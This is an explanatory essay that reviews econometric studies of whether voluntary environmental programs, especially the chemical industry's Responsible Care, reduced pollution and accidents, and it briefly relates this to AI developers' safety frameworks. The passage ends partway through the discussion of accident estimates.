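# Did voluntary environmental programs change what firms did? The causal evidence and its use for judging AI safety frameworks

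## What the studies measure and why it is hard

Since the late 1980s, many firms have joined voluntary environmental programs, promising to cut pollution or accidents by more than the law requires. Economists have studied for about three decades how much joining improves a firm's record. The difficulty has always been that a firm whose record improves in the years after it joins might have improved anyway.

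In a voluntary program, firms agree to do more than the law requires and are free to join or leave. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, sort these programs by who writes the terms. A government may write them and invite firms to join, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did with its 33/50 program for toxic chemicals. A government may also negotiate them with an industry, or a trade association may write them alone, as the American chemical industry did with Responsible Care. Governments in the United States run perhaps as many as 200 of these programs, and the European Union has more than 300. In return, members usually get public recognition and technical advice, and occasionally lighter inspection.

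An AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The capabilities include helping a novice make a biological weapon and carrying out cyberattacks, and the safeguards include protecting a model against theft and holding back its release. The frameworks began as promises that no outsider could enforce, though California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish one. People who argue over the frameworks' worth look to the environmental programs because in both cases companies take on commitments ahead of the law, largely check their own compliance, and may hope that binding rules will then seem less urgent. The environmental programs also have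 a long statistical record, which the frameworks lack. The comparison is limited because each developer writes its own framework, so the nearest thing to "joining" is publishing one.

### The outcome nobody observes

Take one plant in one year. Let Y₁ be its emissions if its owner belongs to the program, and Y₀ its emissions if the owner does not. Then

program effect = Y₁ − Y₀

and a negative number means less pollution. For a member, Y₁ is on record. Y₀ is the counterfactual, what the firm would have done had it not joined, and nobody will ever see it. (For a non-member it is Y₁ that is missing.) Every study in this literature puts some observed quantity in the place of the missing Y₀, and the disputes are mostly about whether the substitute is any good.

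The simplest way to estimate what a member would have done without the program is to look at its own past. Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, distinguishes the change since a reference year from the change relative to "business as usual", and warns that the first, simpler measure tends to overstate a program's effect. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the chemical industry's emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. A typical chemical firm that joined any program in 1990 could have shown a cleaner record six years later, even if the program did nothing. Harrison adds a more demanding comparison, with what regulation would have achieved in the program's place. A program may reduce emissions more than doing nothing would, but less than regulation would.

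The other obvious substitute is the record of firms that stayed out. Here the trouble is self-selection: firms choose whether to join, so members and non-members may differ before the program has done anything. The raw gap between the two groups mixes two things:

members' average − non-members' average = program effect on members + (members' Y₀ − non-members' Y₀)

The term in parentheses is the difference that would have existed without the program. The invented figures below, in tons per plant, illustrate the effect it can have.

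| | Members without the program (unseen) | Members with it | Non-members | Apparent effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless program, clean firms join | 60 | 60 | 100 | −40 | 0 |
| Useful program, dirty firms join | 150 | 120 | 100 | +20 | −30 |

A program can appear to have cut emissions by 40 tons when it had no effect, or to have raised them when it actually cut them by 30 tons.

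The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Coglianese and Nash report that firms that join tend to be larger than other firms, release more toxic substances, and already face more regulation, which resembles the table's lower row. But a firm's decision to join also depends on where its performance is heading, and Harrison recounts an old dispute about this among evaluators of 1970s energy-conservation schemes. Some argued that participants were those who could save energy most cheaply and would have done so anyway, so evaluations overstated the benefit. Keating argued in 1989 that participants were those who stood to gain most from the scheme and would have done less than their neighbors without it, so evaluations understated the benefit. Harrison thinks overstatement is more likely when a program pays no subsidy, because firms that have already paid for improvements can then join for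 the recognition. That presumption is reasonable, but it does not settle any particular case.

### Who joins, and what members do afterwards

Adverse selection is the form of self-selection in which worse performers are the likelier to join. A firm with a poor record has reasons to want the badge: it may deflect critics, or help in court after an accident. Free riding happens later. It means taking the benefits of membership without making the effort it calls for. (King and Lenox call this moral hazard, and some economists keep "free riding" for firms that stay outside and enjoy the industry's better name.)

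Adverse selection and free riding are separate problems, though both make a program look like a refuge for polluters. King and Lenox tested them separately, with one statistical model of which firms belonged and another of how fast emissions improved. A plant that emits 150 tons, against an industry average of 100, might join a program and cut its emissions to 110 when it would otherwise have stayed at 150. That is adverse selection together with a large program effect. An average plant might instead join another program at 100 tons, promise to reach 80 and stay at 100, which is free riding without adverse selection. A regulator might well prefer the program that attracted the dirty plant, because that plant has more emissions to cut.

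So evidence that members are dirtier than non-members does not show that they shirk, and evidence that they improve slowly does not show that the dirtiest firms joined. Slow improvement does not prove shirking either, because a program can require so little that members comply fully without changing anything. The program may also have a spillover, an effect on firms outside it, if non-members adopt members' methods and improve too.

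Adverse selection also makes it harder to measure a program's effect after firms join. King and Lenox found that poor performers in the chemical industry tended to improve faster in the following year, and one of their explanations is chance. A plant that has an accidental release looks much worse that year and better the next. If its owner joined the program in the bad year, a study that didn't account for this would attribute the recovery to the program.

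### Four substitutes for the counterfactual

**Difference-in-differences** compares the change among participants with the change among non-participants over the same period. Lasting differences in level then drop out, and so does anything that moved both groups alike, such as a recession. A small state program gives real figures to work with. In 2007 Ohio's environmental agency invited 100 of the state's largest emitters to join its Tox-Minus Initiative, in which each plant set its own five-year goal for cutting releases. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, give average air emissions per plant, in pounds:

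| | 2003 | 2012 | Change | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 participants | 1,006,044 | 311,980 | −694,064 | −69 |
| 264 non-participants | 272,164 | 100,440 | −171,724 | −63 |
| 48 matched non-participants | 801,059 | 351,697 | −449,362 | −56 |

The program's estimated effect depends on how emissions would have changed without it. Subtracting the second row's change from the first row's gives −522,340 pounds per plant, a large apparent reduction. This method assumes that without the program both groups would have changed by the same number of pounds. But participants initially emitted almost four times as much, and plants with higher emissions can cut more pounds. If both groups would instead have changed by the same percentage, the participants' advantage shrinks to about six percentage points.

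**Matching** tries to make the assumption more believable by comparing each participant with non-participants that have similar measured traits. Griffiths and colleagues used each plant's characteristics before the program to estimate its probability of joining, then paired each participant with a non-participant whose probability was close. The table's bottom row shows the result. The apparent effect shrinks to −244,702 pounds, less than half the earlier figure, but grows in percentage terms to about 13 points. About half of the gap in pounds had already opened by 2008, the year participants first had to submit their plans.

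These are simple subtractions of averages, cruder than the regressions in the paper, but they show how much the results depend on the choice of comparison. Matching works only if plants alike on the measured traits would have fared alike without the program. Plants may also differ in ways that no dataset records, such as the plant manager's enthusiasm. In Ohio, even the measured traits did not match perfectly. The matched non-participants had received 3.5 inspections on average in 2003, while the participants had received 2.3.

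**Fixed effects** remove lasting differences between firms or plants, measured or not, by using only changes within each one. Suppose that over four years, plant A is always a member and emits 50 tons a year, plant B never joins and emits 100, and plant C emits 80 for two years, joins, and emits 70 for the next two. Emissions average about 37 tons lower in member-years than in non-member-years, mostly because A is a clean plant. With fixed effects, the estimate is −10, based entirely on the change at C. The method assumes that other differences between plants stay constant, so nothing else that affects emissions changed at C around the time it joined. A new manager who both signs the pledge and replaces the boiler would violate this assumption.

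A drawback of fixed effects, which King and Lenox point out for their own data, is that plants that are members throughout contribute nothing to the estimate. Where most members join on the first day, the estimate depends on the few that join later or leave, and "no significant effect" may only mean that too few plants changed membership to detect one.

An **instrumental variable** is a factor that shifts the decision to join but affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose an agency holds recruitment workshops in one city, and distance from the city is otherwise unrelated to pollution. Of 100 plants nearby, 60 join, and emissions average 94 tons across all 100. Of 100 plants far away, 20 join, and emissions average 98 tons across all 100. The workshops raised membership by 40 percentage points and lowered average emissions by 4 tons, so each additional membership cut emissions by an average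 of 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 tons. Cleaner firms may still be more likely to join, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because it compares all nearby plants with all distant ones, whether or not they joined. The estimate applies only to plants that joined because of the workshops. It is invalid if distance affects emissions in some other way, for instance because the same office also sends inspectors to nearby plants.

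Good instruments are rare. Griffiths and colleagues call a valid one "fairly difficult" to find for voluntary programs, and did not try to. Ohio's invitation letters encouraged plants to join, but they cannot isolate the effect of membership, because they went to plants chosen for their size and may have affected emissions directly. The main result of the Ohio study is that invited plants made larger cuts, in pounds, whether or not they joined. Perhaps a letter from the regulator made plants think they were being watched. Or perhaps the largest emitters simply had the most to cut; in the comparisons without matching, the invitation effect was not statistically significant in proportional terms.

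Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, avoided part of the problem by using the different dates on which US states adopted pollution-prevention programs, which no single plant chose, instead of comparing joiners with non-joiners. They estimated that the programs lowered the average plant's toxic releases by 11 to 15 percent. They also identified two sources of error that better matching does not remove. The first is other regulation. Substances that the Clean Air Act regulates make up about half of reported toxic releases by weight, so if a new air rule affects members more than non-members, its effect can be mistaken for the program's. The second is spillover from members to non-members. If members cut releases from 100 tons to 80, and non-members learn from them and cut theirs from 100 to 90, difference-in-differences gives an effect of −10 tons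 when the true effect on members was −20.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Most of the pollution studies take their figures from the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a US register to which plants must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals. Congress created it in 1986, after a release from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people (EPA, *The Toxics Release Inventory and Factors to Consider When Using TRI Data*). The statute, the U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms*, at first required reports from manufacturing plants that had ten or more full-time employees and handled a listed chemical above a threshold. The first reports, covering 1987, were due in July 1988. More than 20,000 facilities now report each year, and the list includes more than 800 chemicals and chemical categories, according to EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory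 Data* (2025).

Plants supply these figures themselves. The law lets them use monitoring data they already have or, failing that, "reasonable estimates", and does not require them to install new monitors. A senior official must certify the form, and EPA can fine a plant that breaks the rules. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from EPA's own air monitors and found that the readings did not always show the large drops that firms reported. It also found that the first digits of the figures reported for lead and nitric acid departed from a pattern found in many natural collections of numbers, in which 1 is the most common leading digit and 9 the least common. Figures that people make up or guess also tend to depart from this pattern.

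For a study of program effects, the worst reporting errors are those that change when a firm joins. A plant that always reports 80 percent of its true emissions will still show the right percentage change. But suppose a plant emits 100 tons and reports 80, then joins a program, measures properly for the first time, cuts its emissions to 95 and reports 95. The register shows emissions rising by 15 tons when they actually fell by 5. King and Lenox raise a similar concern, that members may look dirtier than other firms partly because they report more carefully.

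Pounds are also a poor measure of harm, so many researchers weight each chemical by its toxicity before adding up. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by the inverse of the quantity at which federal law requires emergency action after a spill. That quantity is one pound for a highly toxic substance such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for a mildly toxic one such as isopropyl alcohol. A plant that cuts 10,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol and adds 10 pounds of arsenic reduces its raw total by 9,990 pounds, but its weighted total rises by 8, because the alcohol counts for −2 and the arsenic for +10.

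Two careful studies of the same program can disagree because they use different toxicity scales. The weights in EPA's *RSEI Toxicity Weights* run from 0.02 to 1.4 billion and reflect only the effects of long-term exposure on human health, not short-term exposure or damage to wildlife. King and Lenox found a correlation of 0.43 between their own weights and a set that EPA was then developing.

The register's reporting rules have also changed. For plants that make or process a chemical, the reporting threshold fell from 75,000 pounds in the first year to 50,000 and then 25,000, so a plant that made 40,000 pounds a year first appeared in the data for 1989, as if its pollution were new. Bui and Kapon therefore kept only chemicals whose reporting rules had not changed between 1988 and 2003, and only plants that had to report in every one of those years. Plants also drop out of the register. In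 Ohio, 78 of 358 non-participants reported no air emissions in 2012, most of them because they had gone out of business, while only three participants were missing.

Despite its faults, the TRI provides data that voluntary programs almost never do. Plants must report to it whether or not they join a program, so it covers non-members. Its first figures also predate both Responsible Care and 33/50, so researchers can see what members were like before they joined. Without such a source, researchers often have nothing to compare members with. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study of Waste Wise, a federal program to reduce solid waste, that could not estimate the program's effect on waste because it had no data on non-participants. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements. In 118 of them, firms had no duty to report their monitoring results, and in 47 they had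 no duty to monitor at all.

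## Responsible Care and pollution

The American chemical industry is an exception. Two teams have used TRI reports to study how its Responsible Care program affected pollution. Neither found that members' plants became cleaner than comparable plants, and both found some signs that members did worse, though those signs depend heavily on the method used.

### What members promised

The Bhopal disaster of 1984 hurt the reputation of the whole industry, not only Union Carbide's. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. The industry's own polls showed that people did not distinguish between companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A company that cleaned up alone could therefore expect little credit for it.

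The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which later became the American Chemistry Council, had about 180 members with more than 90 percent of US capacity for basic industrial chemicals. According to its *1990-1991 Directory*, the board approved Responsible Care in September 1988, and the members voted that October to change the bylaws to make participation an obligation. King and Lenox date the vote to October 1989 and count participation from 1990. A firm could refuse to participate only by leaving the association.

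Members endorsed ten principles and promised "good faith efforts" to carry out six codes. The codes covered community awareness and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and "product stewardship", which means looking after a chemical once suppliers or customers have it. Their more than 100 management practices specified procedures and staff but set no emissions levels. The pollution prevention code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", preferably at the source, but let each firm decide which wastes and releases to reduce and by how much. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices.

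Once a year each firm assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. Nobody outside the firm checked it. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that at first there was no deadline and only the consultant who added up the results knew how any single firm was doing. The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of a firm that persistently ignored the program, but by the time King and Lenox wrote, it had expelled no one. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains this, because it limits the penalties that competitors may jointly impose. The nuclear industry's safety institute, by contrast, could pass a bad report to a federal regulator.

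The association tightened its oversight during the 1990s. In 1994 it introduced voluntary verification visits, in which a consultant's team of industry managers and outsiders interviewed a company's staff. The team checked whether the company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the resulting report. About half the members had received a visit by July 2000. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to put all the practices in place, and began naming lagging firms to one of its committees. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure. From 1998 each member had to set at least one public performance goal, and in June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the codes and circulate the ranking among them. The association did not require certification by outside auditors until 2002. King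 and Lenox's data end in 1996, before most of these changes.

### Which firms belonged

King and Lenox used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of those firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and ran about a third of the plants.

Comparing chemical plants is awkward because they make such different things. A plant that bottles industrial gases emits little, while one that spins fibers from cellulose emits a lot. King and Lenox therefore judged each plant against others in its own narrow sub-industry. For each sub-industry in each year, they fitted a curve that predicts toxicity-weighted emissions from the plant's size, measured in employees:

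expected emissions = α + β₁ × size + β₂ × size²

A plant's score is its actual emissions minus its expected emissions, in standard deviations, so higher scores are worse. Suppose plants of a certain size and type are expected to emit 40 tons, with a standard deviation of 20. A plant that emits 60 tons scores +1. To score a firm, King and Lenox averaged its plants' scores, giving larger plants more weight. If the firm's only other plant is three times as big and scores −0.2, the firm scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−0.2) = +0.1. The score doesn't measure how dirty the firm's sectors are, so King and Lenox measured that separately, as those sectors' average emissions per employee.

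The firms in the program in 1990 were larger than other chemical firms, more concentrated in chemicals, and better known, which King and Lenox measured by asking business students whether they recognized each company's name or brands. Members also worked in dirtier sectors and were dirty for their sectors. All five differences were statistically significant, but size and sector dirtiness predicted membership more strongly than poor performance relative to the sector did. King and Lenox's equation gives a firm with average values for every trait about a 3 percent chance of membership. That chance rises to about 5 percent if the firm is one standard deviation dirtier relative to its sectors, and to about 9 percent if the firm is one standard deviation larger or its sectors are one standard deviation dirtier.

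King and Lenox interpret the result as adverse selection. That is hard to accept for the first participants, because they had joined a trade association for its lobbying and other services, in some cases long before the program existed, and the association then made the program compulsory. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later study of the same industry by the economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, reports that 89 percent of the plants whose owners took part in Responsible Care had owners that already belonged to the association in 1988 and 1989, compared with 5 percent of other plants. So a group of firms that was already dirtier than average adopted a program for itself. This is unsurprising, since such firms had the most to fear from public anger, but it does not show that the program attracted polluters.

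Firms that joined or left after 1990 provide a fairer test, since they knew what membership involved. King and Lenox compared both groups with firms that never belonged. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were somewhat dirtier for their sectors, but the association was only about half as strong as for the original members and barely reached statistical significance. Firms that left were also dirtier, but they should have been clean if polluters had been crowding in and driving out cleaner firms. King and Lenox reported no evidence that polluters were crowding in or that cleaner firms were leaving, and little evidence that firms joining or leaving differed from existing members.

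King and Lenox measured size by number of workers, which may also exaggerate how dirty members were. A plant with efficient machinery needs fewer workers for the same output, so it looks small for its emissions and gets a bad score. If members had higher labor productivity, as King and Lenox acknowledge they might, part of the gap reflects that productivity rather than how the firms handled pollution. Their evidence supports only the claim that members emitted more than non-members with similar numbers of workers. It gives little reason to think that Responsible Care attracted dirtier firms.

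### How fast members improved

King and Lenox's main regression covers 1990 to 1996 and measures the yearly improvement in each firm's score. It compares members with non-members that had the same starting score, size, visibility, focus on chemicals and mix of sectors. Members improved by 0.045 standard deviations a year less than non-members. When King and Lenox compared individual plants instead of firms, the gap was 0.021. Both differences were statistically significant.

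Without those adjustments, the gap almost disappears. The raw correlation between membership and yearly improvement in the score was −0.004. Members began with worse scores, and firms with bad scores tended to improve faster in the next year, so members should have improved faster than other firms. They improved at about the same rate instead, so they appear slower in the regression.

That adjustment assumes that members and non-members recover from a bad score in the same way, which is doubtful. A small firm with one plant may score badly because of a single accidental release and recover the next year. A large firm's score averages many plants, so a bad score reflects lasting practice more often than bad luck and tends to persist. Members were mostly large firms, so they could seem to recover slowly even if Responsible Care had no effect. The gap is smaller when individual plants are compared,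 where there is no averaging, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

King and Lenox also ran the regression with fixed effects, to remove lasting differences between firms or plants, and the result was no longer significant. For firms, the estimated gap grew from 0.045 to 0.070 standard deviations a year, but its standard error almost tripled. The 95 percent interval runs from a slowdown of about 0.15 to a speed-up of about 0.01. For plants, the estimate shrank to 0.009, with an interval from a slowdown of 0.05 to a speed-up of 0.03. Both intervals include a slowdown, so the loss of significance does not show that the slowdown was an illusion.

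The estimates became so imprecise because they depend on a few dozen firms that joined late or left early. Some of those that left may have done so because the association was pressing them to improve. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticize how King and Lenox estimated employee numbers. King and Lenox started with the numbers for 1996 and worked backwards, for most years using a production ratio that plants report to the TRI. Plants report this ratio inconsistently. If a plant's output fell by a fifth, it might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Such errors distort the estimates most in a method that uses only year-to-year changes.

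The same paper makes a second comparison, often overlooked in discussions of the study, that does not depend on the few firms that changed status. King and Lenox knew which firms belonged to the association before Responsible Care began, so they could test whether those firms' emissions fell faster afterward, and whether other firms' emissions did too. They measured the yearly percentage fall in a firm's or plant's own toxicity-weighted emissions. The table gives the change in that rate after 1990, in percentage points.

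| | Firms | Firms, fixed effects | Plants | Plants, fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-members | +10.8 | +11.9 | +13.1 | +19.3 |
| Members | +1.7 | +1.1 | +5.7 | +10.7 |
| Difference | −9.1 | −10.8 | −7.4 | −8.6 |

The bottom row is a difference-in-differences estimate and is statistically significant in all four versions, including those with fixed effects. King and Lenox conclude that members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began improving faster. The first two columns support this. In the two plant columns, members also began improving faster, but their rate rose only about half as much as non-members'.

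King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps because it turned critics' attention toward firms outside the program. Such a spillover would change the meaning of the table. If the program raised members' yearly improvement by 2 points and non-members' by 11, everyone's emissions would fall faster than without it. Yet the estimated effect on members would be −9, because the estimate assumes that non-members were unaffected by the program. King and Lenox could not test this idea, and any other pressure that began around 1990 and affected non-members more would produce the same table.

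The TRI's falling reporting thresholds might also have distorted the comparison between plants in the program and those outside it. A plant that first had to report a chemical in 1988 or 1989 would seem to have become dirtier, and its later improvement would look like an acceleration. Plants outside the program were smaller on average, so this would have affected them more. King and Lenox used a fixed list of chemicals, but that does not correct for a changing threshold. The data also cover so few years before the program that we can't easily tell whether the two groups' rates of improvement were already diverging.

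King and Lenox blame opportunism, with members benefiting from the program's reputation while making too little effort. Interviews give this some support, though they also suggest that many firms complied with rules that required little. Nash describes a study in which researchers visited 16 mid-sized members in 1995. Some had done little more than document their existing practices, and others mainly used the program to advertise a good record. A third group found it useful for improving their practices, and a few managers called it a "whole new way of thinking". Almost all the firms had become more active in their local communities and stricter with the distributors who carried their chemicals. The TRI would not measure either change, and it has little information about accidents, which were the original reason for the program.

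### Looking for an instrument

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables to address self-selection. The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms. It found that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants owned by non-participating firms. Pollution in the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so joining would have offset roughly four years of that decline. Participation also raised pollution per employee by 15.1 percent.

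The estimate is only as good as the instruments, none of which may affect pollution except through participation. Their working paper explains the choices.

Some of the instruments are traits of the firm's other plants, since the firm decides whether to join but pollution happens at individual plants. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow, and if Dow joins, its Louisiana plant enters the program too. The New Jersey pressure gives Dow no direct reason to change anything in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the share of the other plants' pollution subject to strict federal technology standards, how dirty those plants' sub-industries were, and the characteristics of their neighborhoods, such as income and education.

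The argument requires that nothing learned or changed at one plant affects pollution at another. That is a strong assumption, because engineers who install a new process in New Jersey can take it to Louisiana, and a firm facing strict rules at one site can move its dirtiest production to another. Advocates of Responsible Care also argue that good practice spreads between competing companies at association meetings. If it does, it surely spreads within one company too. These instruments are also unavailable for firms with a single plant, which supply about a third of the observations. Several of the instruments predicted participation weakly or inconsistently.

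**Earlier membership of the association** is a much stronger predictor of participation. A firm that belonged in 1988 and 1989 would usually stay for the lobbying and accept the program as a condition of membership. But the members of 1988 were large, visible companies in dirty industries, and those traits could have affected their pollution in the 1990s regardless of Responsible Care. The statistical model adjusts for size, sub-industry and past pollution, but not for unmeasured traits, such as how closely activists watched a company. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also list shared best practices among the benefits that the association offered before the program, and these could affect pollution directly. Since nearly all participants were earlier members, using this instrument mostly repeats the original comparison between members and everyone else.

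The third instrument is the share of other plants in the same sub-industry whose owners take part, since a firm may join because its rivals have. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger adjust for permanent differences between sub-industries, so the instrument relies on changes in the share over time. Those changes could have causes that also affect pollution. If a sub-industry's customers start to demand cleaner suppliers, more of its firms may join and all of them may cut emissions. The share could also affect pollution through spillovers, because high participation in a sub-industry may change how non-participants behave.

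**Participation in the previous year** predicts participation better than anything else. For an otherwise average plant, it raises the probability of participating from 1.7 to 91 percent. But it is also the least convincing instrument, because a firm probably still has whatever unmeasured reason it had for taking part last year. And if equipment ordered under the program takes a year to install, last year's participation affects this year's pollution directly.

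Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested whether their instruments gave conflicting answers and found no conflict. A conflict would have meant that at least one instrument was invalid, but they caution that no test can prove an instrument valid. Agreement is also weaker evidence of validity when the instruments share a weakness, and two of the instruments, earlier membership and last year's participation, pick out almost the same firms.

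### Why the two versions differ

The working paper used 2,735 plants and 1,523 firms over the same years. Leaving out some controls, its model for pollution per employee is

log pollution this year = ρ × log pollution last year + δ × participation

The estimate of δ was about 0.05, or 5 percent more pollution, and was not statistically significant (95 percent interval: −2 to +12 percent). A few specifications gave increases of 7 to 9 percent, but these were significant only at the 10 percent level.

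The published estimate of 15.1 percent for the same kind of outcome is about three times as large as the working paper's and lies outside the working paper's 95 percent interval. That interval allows only for chance variation in the data, assuming the model is right, and not for changes in the sample, the instruments or the estimation method. The published version has about 540 more plants, and its summary no longer lists last year's participation among the instruments. That omission is unlikely to explain the jump, because the estimate was still 5 percent when the working paper's analysis was run without this instrument. Reasonable choices by the same two economists changed the result from "no detectable effect" to "substantial harm", so the size of the harm is not robust and the existence of any harm is in doubt.

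Neither version finds a detectable reduction in pollution, but this result is a little less firm than the working paper suggests. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger say that participants cut pollution by at most 2 percent, which they call small. However, δ is the effect in a single year, with the previous year's pollution held fixed, and ρ is about 0.9, so most of each year's change carries over into the next. A 2 percent cut repeated every year would leave a plant's pollution about 12 percent lower after ten years than it would otherwise have been. The working paper is therefore stronger evidence against a large reduction than against a modest one.

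It also contains averages that seem to contradict its other results and make Responsible Care look very successful. Between 1990 and 2000, average toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year at participants' plants and by 2.6 percent a year at other plants. This may be partly because a few extremely toxic plants dominate an average, whereas the regressions use proportional changes and count every plant equally. For example, a company might have one plant that emits 1,000 units and nine that emit 1 unit each. If the large plant halves its emissions and the small ones raise theirs by 10 percent, the company's total falls by about 49 percent, but the average change per plant is a 4 percent increase.

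Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that Responsible Care's estimated effect was more favorable the more a plant had polluted the year before. They suggest that shared know-how or pressure from other members may have helped the worst plants. But they found a statistically significant reduction in only 77 yearly observations of participants' plants, compared with a significant increase in 2,459. Total emissions matter more to people who live near these plants than the average percentage change, and an estimate that weighted plants by their emissions could be more favorable to Responsible Care.

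Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that participation might raise pollution because regulators may watch participants less closely or firms may treat joining as a substitute for cleaning up. Their study was not designed to test either explanation. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) place this study and King and Lenox's among those that find voluntary programs "counter-productive at worst", but that label relies on the least stable part of the evidence.

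### The industry's reply

The industry did not dispute King and Lenox's numbers in its published response. Terry Yosie, the association's vice president for Responsible Care, told the Duke Chronicle that the association was taking the criticism seriously (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Yosie pointed out that a new management system had replaced the codes that year and that a compulsory security program had brought in outside verification. Yosie also noted that the United Nations summit in Johannesburg had recognized Responsible Care as a leading initiative. A spokesperson for one member, Georgia-Pacific, said the company believed in the program's goals but could not give specifics about its compliance. The article reported that members had improved "significantly slower" than the industry as a whole, but omitted the caution King and Lenox had attached to that result.

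King gave a more favorable account some years later in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* King wrote that, after some initial resistance, the industry changed the program's leadership, added outside verification and designed a way to discipline firms that fell short. The research may have helped bring about these changes. King also reported later evidence that Responsible Care had raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public worry about the industry, but a program can do this without reducing its members' pollution.

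The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that since 2017 members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent and greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output by 14 percent. The council's *Protecting the Environment* gives the period of the 6 percent fall as 2017 to 2023, which is about 1 percent a year. The data come from members' own reports and public registers, and the council says it does not verify them. It also warns that the 2020 figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

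Even accurate figures of this kind would not show that the program worked, because they contain no estimate of what members would have emitted without it. Federal technology standards for hazardous air pollutants bind members and non-members alike, so members' emissions would probably have fallen anyway. In the 1990s the whole industry's emissions fell steeply, and King and Lenox estimate that firms outside the program sped up their reductions most. The members' total also falls when a recession cuts production, a company moves a plant abroad, or a member resigns. If members together emit 1,000 tons and a company that emits 60 tons leaves the association, the total drops by 6 percent even though no plant has changed anything. The association could avoid counting resignations as reductions by following a fixed list of plants, but it would still need to compare them with similar plants outside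 the program.

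## Responsible Care and accidents

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution but did reduce accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* followed 2,963 chemical plants belonging to 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. Nobody had yet tested whether Responsible Care prevented accidents when a national commission recommended, after the 2010 BP oil spill, that offshore drillers set up a program modeled on it.

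### From a higher accident rate to a large reduction

The accident data come from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety. Employers had to report any accident that killed a worker or put at least three in the hospital. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched these reports to plants in the TRI and counted 304 accidents in 23,780 plant-years (one plant observed for one year). Workers died in 110 of the accidents. They also singled out 212 accidents that Responsible Care should have been best able to prevent. These either involved leaks, high pressure, fires or explosions, or led investigators to cite a safety rule that overlaps with the program's codes.

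Members' plants had accidents in 1.59 percent of plant-years, compared with 1.12 percent at other plants. Part of this gap may reflect plant size, because larger plants have more workers who could be injured. More recent industry figures favor members. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Process Safety Code* (2024) describes members as three times safer than the chemical industry as a whole in 2022, and its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports that their employees' injury and illness rate has fallen by 26 percent since 2017. None of these raw figures estimates how many accidents members would have had if they had not joined the program.

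Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that number with a joint model of joining and accidents, called a bivariate probit. In simplified form:

a firm joins if a × instrument + b × measured traits > ε

a plant has an accident if c × membership + d × measured traits > ν

The measured traits include the plant's size, industry, union status, pollution intensity and past OSHA inspections and fines. ε and ν stand for everything unmeasured, such as how dangerous a particular chemical process is. The model allows them to be correlated, and the estimated correlation was 0.287, which means firms that joined for unmeasured reasons also tended to have plants that were more dangerous for unmeasured reasons. If so, members' plants would have had many more accidents without the program than their measured traits suggest.

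The instrument that helps separate this hidden danger from the effect of membership is the share of a firm's toxic releases that consists of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law requires plants to control these pollutants with strict technology. A firm with a high share has to cut pollution anyway, so it can follow the program's pollution code at little extra expense and gain publicity by joining. Firms with higher shares were more likely to belong. If plants are alike on every measured trait, but those whose owners have this outside reason to join have fewer accidents, the model attributes the difference to membership. This assumes that the pollutant share affects accidents only through membership.

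The estimated effect of membership, c, was −0.542 standard deviations of the unmeasured factors. A plant with a 4.3 percent chance of an accident is 1.72 standard deviations below the point at which one occurs. Membership puts it 2.26 standard deviations below that point, where the chance is about 1.2 percent. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran made this calculation for every member plant and averaged the results. The table gives accidents per 100 plants a year.

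| | Non-members, observed | Members, observed | Members, predicted without membership | Members, predicted with membership | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 1.12 | 1.59 | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Accidents most relevant to the program | 0.74 | 1.19 | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

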